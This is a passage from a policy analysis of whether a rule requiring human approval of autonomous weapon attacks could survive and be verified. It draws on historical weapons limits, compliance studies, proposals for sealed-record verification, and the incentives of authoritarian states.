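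The United States abandoned the rule faster. Within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the navy ordered its forces to "execute unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan". Naval planners had already concluded that Japan, an island country that imported its oil and much of its food, was vulnerable to blockade. The order was not a response to any Japanese submarine campaign against American shipping. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost.

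After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the 1936 rules on submarine warfare, but did not base his sentence on those breaches because Britain and the United States had fought in a similar way. The rules formally remained in force.

### The bombing of cities

International rules from 1907 forbade the bombardment of undefended towns, but the major powers never adopted a detailed code for aircraft. When war broke out in 1939, President Roosevelt asked both sides not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany agreed on condition that their enemies did the same. Germany bombed Warsaw in the first month of the war, and Poland could not retaliate.

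Restraint lasted longer between Britain and Germany. According to CNAS, Hitler at first avoided bombing British cities because he feared that Britain would respond in kind. Britain began bombing industrial targets in Germany in May 1940, after a German raid destroyed the centre of Rotterdam. One night in August, German crews hit central London by mistake. British bombers attacked Berlin the next night, and in September Germany started bombing London in earnest.

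The rule to bomb only military targets was hard to follow, because factories and railway yards stood among houses and crews could seldom find their targets in the dark. A British review in 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. The government could stop the raids or accept that they would hit towns, and in February 1942 it ordered Bomber Command to aim at the morale of industrial workers.

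Each side noticed the other's breaches and could retaliate, as cooperation in a repeated game requires. But neither could tell an accidental breach from a deliberate one, so a navigation error helped end the restraint. Armies that attack with drones have the same problem, because a drone may hit a clinic as a result of faulty software, a careless operator or an order.

### Blinding lasers

By the mid-1990s the United States and China had developed portable lasers that could damage soldiers' eyes, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. In October 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The American programme ended that month. Russia, China and the United States have all accepted the ban, and no army is known to have used such a weapon in battle since.

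Armies gave up little under the ban on blinding lasers. They kept lasers that guide bombs, measure distance and dazzle, so they could still disrupt an enemy's aim. Few had bought blinding lasers, and no branch of any army depended on them. CNAS thinks this is part of why early bans are easier.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

The treaty against anti-personnel mines is a harder test, because many armies had used them for decades. In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban, and 122 did so in December 1997. Since then, 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), citing the ban campaign's annual *Landmine Monitor*. China, Russia and the United States did not join, but for years even the main countries outside the treaty largely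 avoided using mines. Abramson reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) that the United States used them only once after the treaty took effect, in Afghanistan in 2002.

The landmine ban influenced states outside it, but that influence was easy to reverse. American presidents changed policy back and forth. In late 2024 the Biden administration made an exception to its own rules to send mines to Ukraine, and on 2 December 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the limits on where American forces may lay them. Russia has used mines heavily throughout its invasion of Ukraine.

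The 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, has divided countries more sharply. Ten countries used the weapons in the ban's first 15 years, and UN News (2025) reported that none of them belonged to the treaty. In the most recent reporting period, the users were Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, according to Mines Action Canada. Israel and the United States have also been accused of using them, but campaign researchers could not verify the allegations, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026).

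The ban has not stopped the supply either. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reports that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to transfer nearly 50,000 American-made ones. The treaty has held among the countries that joined it and had much less effect on the rest.

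### The exits of 2024 to 2026

In September 2024 Lithuania gave notice that it would leave the treaty banning cluster munitions, and it left six months later. It was the first country to leave a humanitarian arms control treaty, according to the Stockholm institute SIPRI. Its government argued that Russia's war had changed the threat and that Lithuania could not safely give up an effective means of defence. According to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025), at least 47 countries condemned the decision.

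The exits from the landmine ban followed within months. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and in April Finland's prime minister announced that his country intended to leave too. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) gives the dates on which the countries gave notice. Each exit took effect six months after notice.

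| Country | Treaty | Notice given | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | Left on 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | Left on 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | Left on 10 January 2026 |
| Ukraine | Landmines | 21 July 2025, of a "suspension" | Rejected by the other members in December 2025 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | Left on 20 February 2026 |

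The governments gave similar reasons. Estonia told the UN that it was acting "under exceptional circumstances" because of Russia's war against Ukraine. The four defence ministers said they wanted to show that their countries could use "every necessary measure" to defend themselves. All five promised to keep following humanitarian law.

*Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), a brief for an Estonian defence institute, adds two reasons for leaving, both from the war in Ukraine. In 2023 Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive along a fortified line more than 800 kilometres long. Ukraine's case also showed that a member cannot leave during a war, so the five left "while they still had the opportunity to do so lawfully". The Baltic states say they would lay mines only once fighting had started, and Delval and Rogers think the public announcements were partly meant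 to deter Russia.

Ukraine had been laying mines while a member, and it tried to suspend the treaty until the war ends. Its foreign ministry said that nobody could have foreseen the present circumstances when it joined. Treaty law allows a state to rely on a fundamental change of circumstances, but Delval and Rogers find the argument hard to sustain because the treaty's purpose is to restrain mine use in war. At their meeting in December 2025, the other members affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They expressed only "regret" about the five exits, and New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said that this was too weak.

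No further country had left the mine ban treaty by early December 2026. Lebanon has joined, as the Marshall Islands and Tonga did in 2025, bringing the treaty to 162 members, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). But Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, so it has to rebuild its capacity.

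The exits from the mine ban support part of the critics' argument against a rule of human control. Mines proved valuable in a nearby war, the main threat came from a state outside the ban, and the members most exposed to that threat left. The exits fit less well with the critics' other claim, that such a rule disarms scrupulous states when war comes. The five states left openly in peacetime, and Ukraine, which could not leave, used mines anyway.

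### What the studies of many wars found

Single cases can support almost any theory, so political scientists have also looked for patterns across cases. Three studies reach different conclusions, partly because they measure different things.

In *Covenants Without the Sword* (2006), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco examined all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that states that had joined the Hague or Geneva conventions deliberately killed fewer enemy civilians than states that had not. This held for democracies and for wars in which both sides had joined. The kind of war mattered much more. States killed more civilians in long wars, in wars of attrition, against guerrillas and when they wanted to take territory.

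*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) is more encouraging. It compares how well the two sides in twentieth-century wars kept the rules on subjects including prisoners, gas, civilians and conduct at sea. Compliance was better where both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, because each then expected the other to answer a breach in kind and to stop retaliating once the breach ended. Ratification made democracies more likely to comply but did not change how other governments behaved.

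The two findings can both be true. Valentino and colleagues counted civilian deaths, and Morrow also found that states often do badly in their treatment of civilians. He found that compliance falls when more people have the opportunity to break a rule. Thousands of soldiers can shoot a prisoner or loot a house, but only a few commanders can order a gas attack, and the rules on gas have one of the best compliance records in his data. A different explanation for the effect of ratification is that governments join treaties they already intend to keep. Morrow reads a democracy's signature as a signal of that intention, so the willingness to comply may have existed before the treaty.

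A rule of human control over weapons looks more like the rules on treating prisoners, which soldiers can break on their own, than the ban on gas, which usually takes a decision by senior commanders to break. If the difference between a supervised and an unsupervised attack is a setting on a drone, every crew at the front can break the rule. A government could keep that decision at a higher level by buying drones that cannot attack without approval, but its crews would then be unable to attack unsupervised even when jamming cuts their link to the drone.

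Morrow's theory also helps to explain the collapse of the submarine rules. Posner's review of Morrow's later book, *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, describes two situations in which the threat of retaliation fails. A state may gain by breaking a rule even if the enemy breaks it too, or it may expect the enemy to break the rule because the rule hurts the enemy most. Germany was in the first situation in 1939. Britain depended on imports by sea much more than Germany did, so Germany could gain from unrestricted submarine warfare even if both sides waged it. A state with few soldiers and a good software industry may one day make a similar calculation about autonomous drones. Morrow's book, *Order within anarchy*, also finds that violations tend to come early in wars, so a government that learns of its enemy's intentions only in combat has little time to prepare.

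Jeffrey Legro, in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), asked why the limits on submarines, bombing and gas fared so differently in the Second World War. He rated each norm by how precise it was, how long it had lasted and how widely states accepted it. On that basis the submarine rules should have held best, since they were the most precise and the great naval powers had all signed them, but they were among the first to fail. The vaguer ban on bombing civilians held for months between Britain and Germany, and the ban on gas held throughout the war.

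Legro found that each armed service's culture, meaning the kind of war it had prepared to fight, was a better predictor. Germany's submariners had trained to attack shipping and pressed for fewer limits. The British navy relied on surface ships and was slower to drop the rules. The Royal Air Force had built its identity around bombing the enemy's homeland, while the German air force had prepared mainly to support the army. None of the armies wanted to fight with gas.

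A service's culture partly reflects its circumstances. The weaker German surface fleet gave its officers good reason to favor submarines, so a critic could say that Legro has measured how useful submarines were, not the navy's culture. His theory may still apply to drones, which Ukraine made a separate branch of its armed forces in 2024, as Russia has since done. Officers in such a branch will depend on drones for their careers, as U-boat officers did on submarines, and they may press for fewer limits than an army in which infantry officers decide.

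### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases on the factors that come up most often in these studies. The ratings are judgements about the period when each limit faced its main test.

| Limit | Military value | Horror | Breach visible? | Holders | Could victims reply in kind? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Moderate, less against masks | Very high | Usually | Few in 1939 | Yes in Europe, no in Ethiopia or Syria | Held between the main European powers, broken against the weak |
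| Sinking merchant ships on sight | Very high against islands | Moderate | Yes | Few navies | Yes, but with unequal effect | Collapsed in hours to months |
| Bombing cities | High, as air forces saw it | High | Yes, but not the intention | Few air forces | Yes | Collapsed within about a year |
| Blinding lasers | Low, with substitutes | High | Probably, from the injuries | Very few | Yes | Has held |
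| Landmines | Moderate, high for a defender | High for civilians | Yes, but not always who laid them | Many | Yes for outsiders, no for members | Held for about 25 years, then failed near Russia |
| Cluster munitions | Moderate to high | High for civilians | Yes, unexploded bombs remain | Many | Yes for outsiders, no for members | Members comply, several outsiders do not |
| Autonomous weapons | High under jamming and against many targets | Disputed | Seldom | Many, and rising | Yes, quickly | Not yet settled |

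No single factor in the table explains the outcomes. The bombing rule failed even though few states held the weapons, breaches were visible, and both sides could retaliate. With six past cases and five factors, several explanations fit equally well. Watts and the law professor Rebecca Crootof agree with CNAS that military effectiveness matters most. The table broadly supports this view, because the two rules that failed fastest covered weapons that their owners hoped would win the war.

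CNAS adds that the submarine and bombing rules differed from the others in how hard they were to follow in practice. Militaries can easily refrain from using gas. But a submarine could not safely stop a ship, and a bomber could not reliably find a factory at night, so obeying the rules meant giving up most of the weapon's value.

A rule of human control combines both kinds of limit. While a drone's radio link works, compliance is about as easy as it is with gas, but once jamming cuts the link, the crew is in the position of the submarine captain in 1939. The rule's survival would then depend more on how much of the fighting takes place under each condition than on how many states had signed it.

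Watts, whose argument about reciprocity appeared above, sorts weapons into those that tolerate regulation and those that resist it. CNAS lists the six properties he looks at. Autonomous weapons come out mostly on the resistant side:

- Effective weapons resist regulation, and software can keep attacking where a remote pilot cannot.
- Widely deployed weapons resist it too. Few armies depend on attacks without approval yet, but both sides in Ukraine already use the drones and much of the software.
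- Weapons whose wounds field hospitals know how to treat are hard to ban. An autonomous drone carries the same explosives as a piloted one.
- Powerful states often try to limit weapons that upset the military order, but such efforts rarely succeed. Cheap swarms might do that to the great powers, though two of them opposed binding rules in Geneva.
- The record for novel weapons is mixed.
- Notoriety helps, and here campaigners have done well, with films, polls and the phrase "killer robots".

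Another of Crootof's criteria, whether a weapon is the only means to an end, supports the same conclusion. Autonomy is nearly the only way to continue an attack after the radio link is lost, apart from drones that trail an optical cable.

### Whether limits survive only on weapons that nobody needs

The table seems to support the critics' reply about gas, that armies give up only weapons they do not much want. CNAS partly agrees, pointing out that states keep nuclear weapons, which are plainly more horrible than gas, because they are decisive.

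Two older cases show how much limits on weapons depend on whether a state has rivals. In 1139 a church council banned the use of the crossbow against Christians, but European armies used it widely by the end of the century, because a ruler without crossbowmen would have faced rivals who had them. Japan's feudal lords used guns in large numbers in the sixteenth century, but after Tokugawa Ieyasu won control of the country in 1603, his government concentrated the gunsmiths in one city and approved almost no orders. Japan could largely give up an effective weapon for some 250 years because the government had ended the civil wars and faced no serious enemy at home or abroad, so its success is no guide to limits between competitors.

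The American decision not to use gas on Iwo Jima is hard to explain if, as the critics claim, armies renounce only weapons they have no use for. When American marines attacked the island in February 1945, it had no civilians, and about 21,000 Japanese soldiers had dug themselves into caves and tunnels. Gas is heavier than air and sinks into such places. Japan could not have gassed an American city in return, and nearly 7,000 Americans died taking the island. American planners had studied the use of gas in the Pacific, but Roosevelt had promised in 1943 not to use it first, and the United States kept the promise. Fear of reprisals was part of the reason, since Japan could still have used gas in China and the war in Europe had not ended.

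The comparison of treaty members with outsiders has a similar weakness. Every recent user of cluster munitions is outside the treaty, which could mean that the ban worked or that countries that meant to use the weapons refused to join. A better comparison would follow countries that joined a treaty, valued the weapon it banned and then came under threat, as a few members of the landmine treaty did. Of the six NATO countries in that treaty that border Russia, five have left and Norway has decided to stay. Norway's short Arctic frontier is easier to defend than the plains of Poland or Lithuania, so its choice does not prove that the norm was stronger there. The nearly 160 other members have also stayed, but most of them face no comparable threat and have little need for mines.

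## Whether breaches could be detected

Compliance with a rule that a person must approve every attack is hard to verify by inspection, because the same drone could attack with or without that approval.

### One weapon with two modes

Some drones can find, track and rank targets by themselves and then wait for an operator's signal to attack. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a working paper for the academics' committee to which Sauer belongs, Gubrud and Altmann wrote that making such a drone autonomous could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". A commander can achieve the same effect without changing the software by ordering crews to approve whatever the machine proposes.

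Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that some weapons that can act on their own are semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". One likely example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks with other drones, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack.

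An inspector who took apart an Altius drone would learn little about whether its owner kept the rule of human control. The hardware would not show a breach if a treaty prohibited only attacks without human control. If the treaty prohibited the capability for such attacks, as Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013, an army that had it would be in breach even if a person made every decision.

Arms inspectors have solved a similar problem when the banned and permitted weapons differed physically. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from outside, but the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). An operator's approval has no physical trace that an instrument could measure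 on a parked drone.

### Why inspection gives away too much

Inspectors could learn more if armies let them read the code and visit any unit without notice. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers an explanation for why armies seldom agree to anything like this, using a model of two states in which one might secretly arm while the other watches. Inspection has to make cheating risky enough to deter it, without revealing so much else that the watching state would rather use the information to attack or out-arm its partner than keep the deal.

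A deal that relies on inspection is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough inspection to deter cheating. Deterring cheating takes more inspection when a state could arm faster or would gain more by arming. A state can safely allow less inspection when the inspected sites hold other secrets. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting the cheating, because they could add inspections until detection was certain.

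Coe and Vaynman find the same tension in the history of arms control. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could observe under construction, but not armies or air forces. France wanted inspections, and Britain resisted them because they would expose its weaknesses. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion.

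For weapon software, the monitoring needed to detect breaches (*m*) is high, and the monitoring an army can safely accept (*M*) is very low. If a crew can change a setting in minutes, detecting breaches requires close to constant surveillance of every unit. But the code shows how a drone distinguishes a tank from a decoy, and an enemy who knew that could fool every drone of the type. An army that followed the rule would therefore refuse inspectors for the same reason as one that broke it. Even full access might not be enough, since an army could load a different version once the inspectors had left.

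In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 weapon technologies. They describe a "dead zone" of technologies that are hard to tell from civilian equipment and widely used by both armies and businesses. States have failed to agree limits on almost all of these, including modern drones, and Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fare no better. A rule of human control may be even harder to verify, because inspectors would have to distinguish two military uses of the same weapon. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate what armies do with such technology instead of what they own, although states could then respond only after the damage was done.

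### A sealed record of every attack

Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would check conduct in this way. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, gives the fullest account of how it would work:

1. During each attack, the control station records the video and data that the operator saw, the commands, the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the commander.
2. The weapon separately records when it fired.
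3. Software turns each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the data. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash.
4. Devices with a published design, called glass boxes, store the hashes and the times. The control station sends its code to the weapon immediately after the attack, which shows that the two were in contact. Its time stamp must be earlier than the weapon's.
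5. An international organisation collects the hashes, while the army keeps the records.
6. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation asks for the records of certain attacks, either at random or because someone has raised a doubt. It computes the hashes again, and if they match, nobody has changed the records.

The scheme largely avoids the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because a stolen hash would reveal nothing to an enemy. Sealing information now and opening it later has a precedent in arms control. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) reports that Richard Garwin proposed in 1990 that NATO and the Soviet Union use similar codes to declare their conventional forces in Europe.

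Sealed records would reveal when an army's registered drones had fired without a command. They would also reveal some token approval, since an operator who accepted forty targets in a minute would leave forty time stamps only seconds apart. Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of records. If one attack in a hundred lacked a proper command, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such attack, even if the army had made 100,000 attacks.

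An army could cheat the scheme in several ways. A hash shows that a record has not changed since the army sealed it, but the army could have staged the scene in front of the camera. Gubrud and Altmann concede that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult. An army could also use unregistered drones without glass boxes. Their attacks would not appear in the sample, so inspectors would need a wreck or a witness to learn of them.

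Jamming is a harder problem because it also affects armies that follow the rule. A drone that explodes on impact destroys its own record, so Altmann proposes that it send its data to the control station before the attack. A drone that has lost its link can't do that. If a pilot marks a tank and the link then fails, the record ends there, and it looks the same whether the software stayed on the tank or switched to a truck. The scheme is therefore weakest under jamming, which is also when an army has the most to gain from breaking the rule.

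Altmann considers the extra cost negligible because armies already record remote attacks. That is plausible for large armed drones, but less so for cheap ones that armies use up by the thousand, since each would need a glass box or a working link. Altmann also says that researchers still need to systematically study how states could cheat.

### What an opponent can see for itself

An army can learn some things about an enemy's weapons without the enemy's consent. If states banned all uncrewed armed vehicles, they could use inspectors or satellites to look for weapon mounts and bomb bays. Altmann would prefer such a ban but thinks it is too late, because too many countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon.

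The most useful remaining visible feature is whether a drone has any means of receiving commands. A drone that has none either chose its target alone or struck one that a person had fixed before launch. An army could defeat this check by fitting a receiver that nobody uses. Kallenborn (2025) argues in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that the absence of a specialised AI chip is strong evidence that a drone cannot act alone. But Kallenborn also mentions hobbyists who have built autonomous paintball turrets at home, so a crude weapon may not need special hardware.

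Gubrud and Altmann expect an army to need long trials before it has a powerful autonomous weapon, and think large trials would be hard to hide. This seems right for a navy's swarm of armed boats, but less so for the ten quadcopters near Bakhmut. An army could also have an operator watch its trials and never intervene, so that they would look like tests of a permitted weapon.

A weapon's behaviour in battle can also suggest that no person is controlling it. It may react faster than a person could, or a swarm may split into more groups than the enemy has operators to steer. Kallenborn warns that hundreds of drones following routes set before launch can look like a coordinated swarm, so an observer should look for changes of course in response to events. A cheat could hide fast reactions by programming each drone to wait a few seconds before attacking, which would sacrifice some speed but still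 let the drone attack under jamming.

Armies lose many drones, and investigators can search the wrecks for flight logs, images and parts they can trace to a supplier. Ukrainian technicians learned this way that the Russian V2U lacked the equipment an operator would need to control it. Encryption and self-destruct charges make such work harder. A drone like the Altius would be harder to judge, because a wreck with both a working link and recognition software shows what the weapon could do, but not whether the operator or the software chose the target. Outsiders also may not trust the findings, because the enemy usually holds the wreck.

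### Informers, declarations and locked chips

People inside an army could reveal breaches that wreckage wouldn't show, such as an order to approve every target or a staged recording. Gubrud and Altmann propose that national laws require soldiers and citizens to report violations. If an army switched its weapons to autonomous mode along a whole front, thousands of people would know. Kallenborn notes that intercepted messages might also reveal such an order. An army could limit the risk of exposure by confining the practice to a few trusted units and punishing anyone who talked. Loyalty would also keep soldiers quiet, since they have little reason to report a setting that keeps their unit alive.

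Governments could also declare which weapons they have and what the software can do. Altmann suggests exchanging photographs and measurements of remotely operated weapons, as European armies did for tanks. The Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports that information exchanges and a voluntary pledge were among the ideas at UN talks in Geneva on military AI. A declaration helps to expose a state if someone later finds a weapon that contradicts it. But a government can lie, or call a weapon semi-autonomous without disclosing its autonomous mode. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, fear a repeat of the Biological Weapons Convention, under which states report voluntarily and nobody verifies the reports.

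Countries that import weapons can ask for tests as well as declarations. Between 2000 and 2024, the African Union and 19 African countries acquired 167 drone systems with autonomous features, according to a study cited in The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026). The buyers often can't check what the software does. *Buyer Beware* recommends contracts that require suppliers to declare autonomous functions, allow tests at delivery and after every update, and let the buyer suspend a system that fails. Such contracts would catch a supplier who misdescribed a product, but would not restrain a buyer who wanted the autonomous mode or a country that builds its own drones.

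Another proposal is to put the check inside the weapon. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove to outsiders how the chip is working. States might use them to show that their drones require a person in the loop, but an army could stop providing the proof at any moment. A chip that blocked forbidden software would be a stronger guarantee, though the army might replace it when war came. Aarne and Petrie call the idea quite speculative. They think arrangements based on proof alone could still last if both sides wanted them and could answer a breach in kind.

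Fujimoto and Benz propose monitoring the computing power that armies use to develop AI. That might reveal a large military project, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Recognising trucks from a drone is one such use.

### Investigating without inspectors

States already keep many weapons rules without inspections. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers, and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, although none of these bans includes compliance measures. CNAS also finds that formal verification is unnecessary if states can see by other means whether a rival is complying.

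Outside observers often can't tell whether a person approved a strike, since the damage looks the same either way. In 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. Some analysts concluded that it had operated autonomously. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it that way, and the manufacturer disputes that the drone was autonomous.

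Investigators of other war crimes also have to establish facts that the rubble does not show, such as what a commander knew. On 28 February 2026, an American missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, where the authorities recorded 168 dead. According to Wan and colleagues, Military Times attributed the strike to old data in an AI targeting system that still listed the site as a military compound. Investigators could not have established that cause from the crater. Orders, logs and witnesses can sometimes also show whether a person approved an attack, especially in a country with a free press.

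But such investigations usually begin because someone was killed who should not have been. Most unsupervised strikes in a war between armies would hit soldiers and vehicles, which are lawful targets, so few outsiders would have a reason to ask how the drone chose them. Of the known cases, the strike in Zaporizhzhia drew investigators because it killed civilians, while the attack near Bakhmut became known through the manufacturer's account.

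Gubrud and Altmann are more optimistic. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they argue that sealed records, routine inspections of facilities and national intelligence would together deter cheating, because the risk would outweigh "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". Those benefits look less hypothetical to an army whose drones keep losing the links to their operators, since autonomous drones can operate without them. Mutual restraint also depends on the threat of retaliation, which is weaker when a breach is confirmed only months after the attack.

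States could adopt sealed records before any treaty exists, if a trusted intermediary held the hashes. Altmann suggests this as a way to build confidence, and an honest army could also use the records to answer false accusations. The forces in Libya could have used such a record to show whether a person had directed the Kargu-2, but only if they had started sealing their records before the accusation.

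## Whether authoritarian states want humans kept in control

If outsiders can seldom tell whether a person approved an attack, a government has to judge its rivals largely by their interests. Critics of the human control norm take those interests for granted. Robert Work worried about competitors who would delegate more readily than the United States, and the NSCAI thought Russian and Chinese promises would probably be empty. Yet the rulers of Russia and China worry, as few democratic leaders do, about losing control of their own armies. That worry can make a ruler want either to keep people in the decision to attack or to remove them from it.

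### Reasons to keep people in charge

The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Communist Party, not the Chinese state, and the party has insisted on absolute leadership of it since Mao's time. Political commissars share authority with commanders throughout the force, and Xi Jinping chairs the commission that runs it. Software that decides when to open fire fits poorly with this system because it takes the decision away from the people the party has vetted. Kania saw a related reluctance in Chinese commanders who hesitate to delegate even to their own junior officers.

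Rulers also want to decide when they go to war. If a Chinese drone ship misread a manoeuvre in the South China Sea and fired, Xi would face a crisis that nobody in Beijing had ordered. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that leaders dislike limiting their own options over escalation, and that militaries want weapons that work. Leaders and militaries in democracies have the same motives, and neither motive depends on a treaty.

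### Soldiers who refuse and machines that cannot

In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the Chinese 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities jailed him, and his army went in under another commander. A machine would not have refused, and Horowitz wrote in 2018 that outsourcing some military decisions to algorithms is "inherently attractive" to autocrats because they do not trust their people.

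Horowitz develops the argument in a 2026 article. An autocrat may at first be wary of AI, since giving power to a machine seems to conflict with keeping power at the centre. But a fighter squadron needs pilots, who can turn their weapons on the regime. If robots replaced them, a small group of loyalists could run large units from command posts. Horowitz thinks the same logic applies to nuclear weapons. A ruler who doubts his officers may fear that they will disobey a launch order, and having fewer people between him and the missile gives him more authority.

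Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) considers a regime using autonomous weapons against its own population to stay in power, a use that most of the debate leaves out. A CCW protocol would do little about this, because the convention does not apply to riots and similar disturbances.

Horowitz's argument supports taking soldiers off the battlefield better than it supports taking people out of the decision. A trusted officer in a command post can approve every strike by a remotely piloted drone, so the regime can protect itself against mutiny and still keep human control. It needs autonomous attack only if the enemy jams the drones' communication links or there are too few loyal operators. For example, a ruler who trusts 500 operators and wants 10,000 drones in the air at once must assign 20 drones to each operator.

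Machines also obey whoever controls them. In June 2023 the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent a column of his Wagner fighters towards Moscow, and most of the regular units along the way did little to stop it. Drones run from the Kremlin might have attacked the column without hesitating, but drones under Prigozhin's control would have made the mutiny more dangerous.

### How fear of a coup points both ways

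In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge examines why some dictators' armies fight well and others badly, looking at how they promote officers, train, arrange command and manage information. A regime that fears a coup tends to promote loyal officers over able ones, limit exercises, make commanders wait for orders and stop units from talking to one another. These practices make a coup harder but also make the army worse at fighting. A regime that worries more about foreign enemies can do the opposite.

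Applied to autonomous weapons, each of the four practices gives a ruler who fears a coup an argument for them and an argument against.

| Practice | What the ruler does | Why autonomous weapons appeal | Why they alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Picks loyal officers | Software can make up for weak ones | Programmers and controllers gain power |
| Training | Limits large exercises | Fewer crews need training | The weapons need large trials |
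| Command | Decides at the centre | Machines carry out orders without objecting | The centre can't recall a drone that has no link |
| Information | Keeps units apart | Headquarters sees more for itself | Swarms and shared targeting need connected units |

Horowitz notes, however, that many autocrats set up rival forces to watch each other, as Russia has with a National Guard separate from the army, and that concentrating robots in one command would undo this arrangement. Leninist regimes such as China tend not to divide their forces this way, so he expects them to be more drawn to centralised machines.

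A ruler's distrust of his officers is weak evidence about whether he wants humans kept in control of weapons. In October 2025 the Chinese Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The official reason was corruption. If Xi doubts his generals, he could keep every important decision with people he has picked himself, or he could rely less on generals and more on automated systems.

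The balance can also shift during a war. In the early years of the Iran-Iraq war, one of Talmadge's cases, Saddam Hussein kept tight control of his commanders. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he came to fear defeat more than he feared his officers, so he allowed better training and gave commanders more freedom. In April 1988 Iraqi troops retook Faw in less than two days. A regime that keeps people in the decision during peacetime because it wants control might remove them if it feared losing a war.

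### What China says, writes and buys

In 2022 Chinese President Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities, according to Oxford Analytica. But Chinese diplomats have repeatedly supported a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and Xi joined Biden in saying that people should control the use of nuclear weapons.

The ban that China supports is very narrow. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, find "many shades of grey" in how China understands the relation between people and machines in war, and point out that it promotes a narrow definition of what a ban would cover. A 2022 Chinese working paper listed five features of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, runs without human control during its whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and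 learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. Few officers would want a weapon with all five. A drone that hunts tanks by itself but has an off switch would be legal under such a ban, so China could support it and give up almost nothing.

It is hard to tell from published doctrine whether China wants humans kept in control of weapons. Chinese strategists expect "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI and related technologies shape how armies fight, but the PLA has released no official concept for it and keeps the definition vague. Researchers therefore read what officers and engineers write in professional journals. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick (2024) collected 130 Chinese-language articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA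 officers or researchers at its academies wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16.

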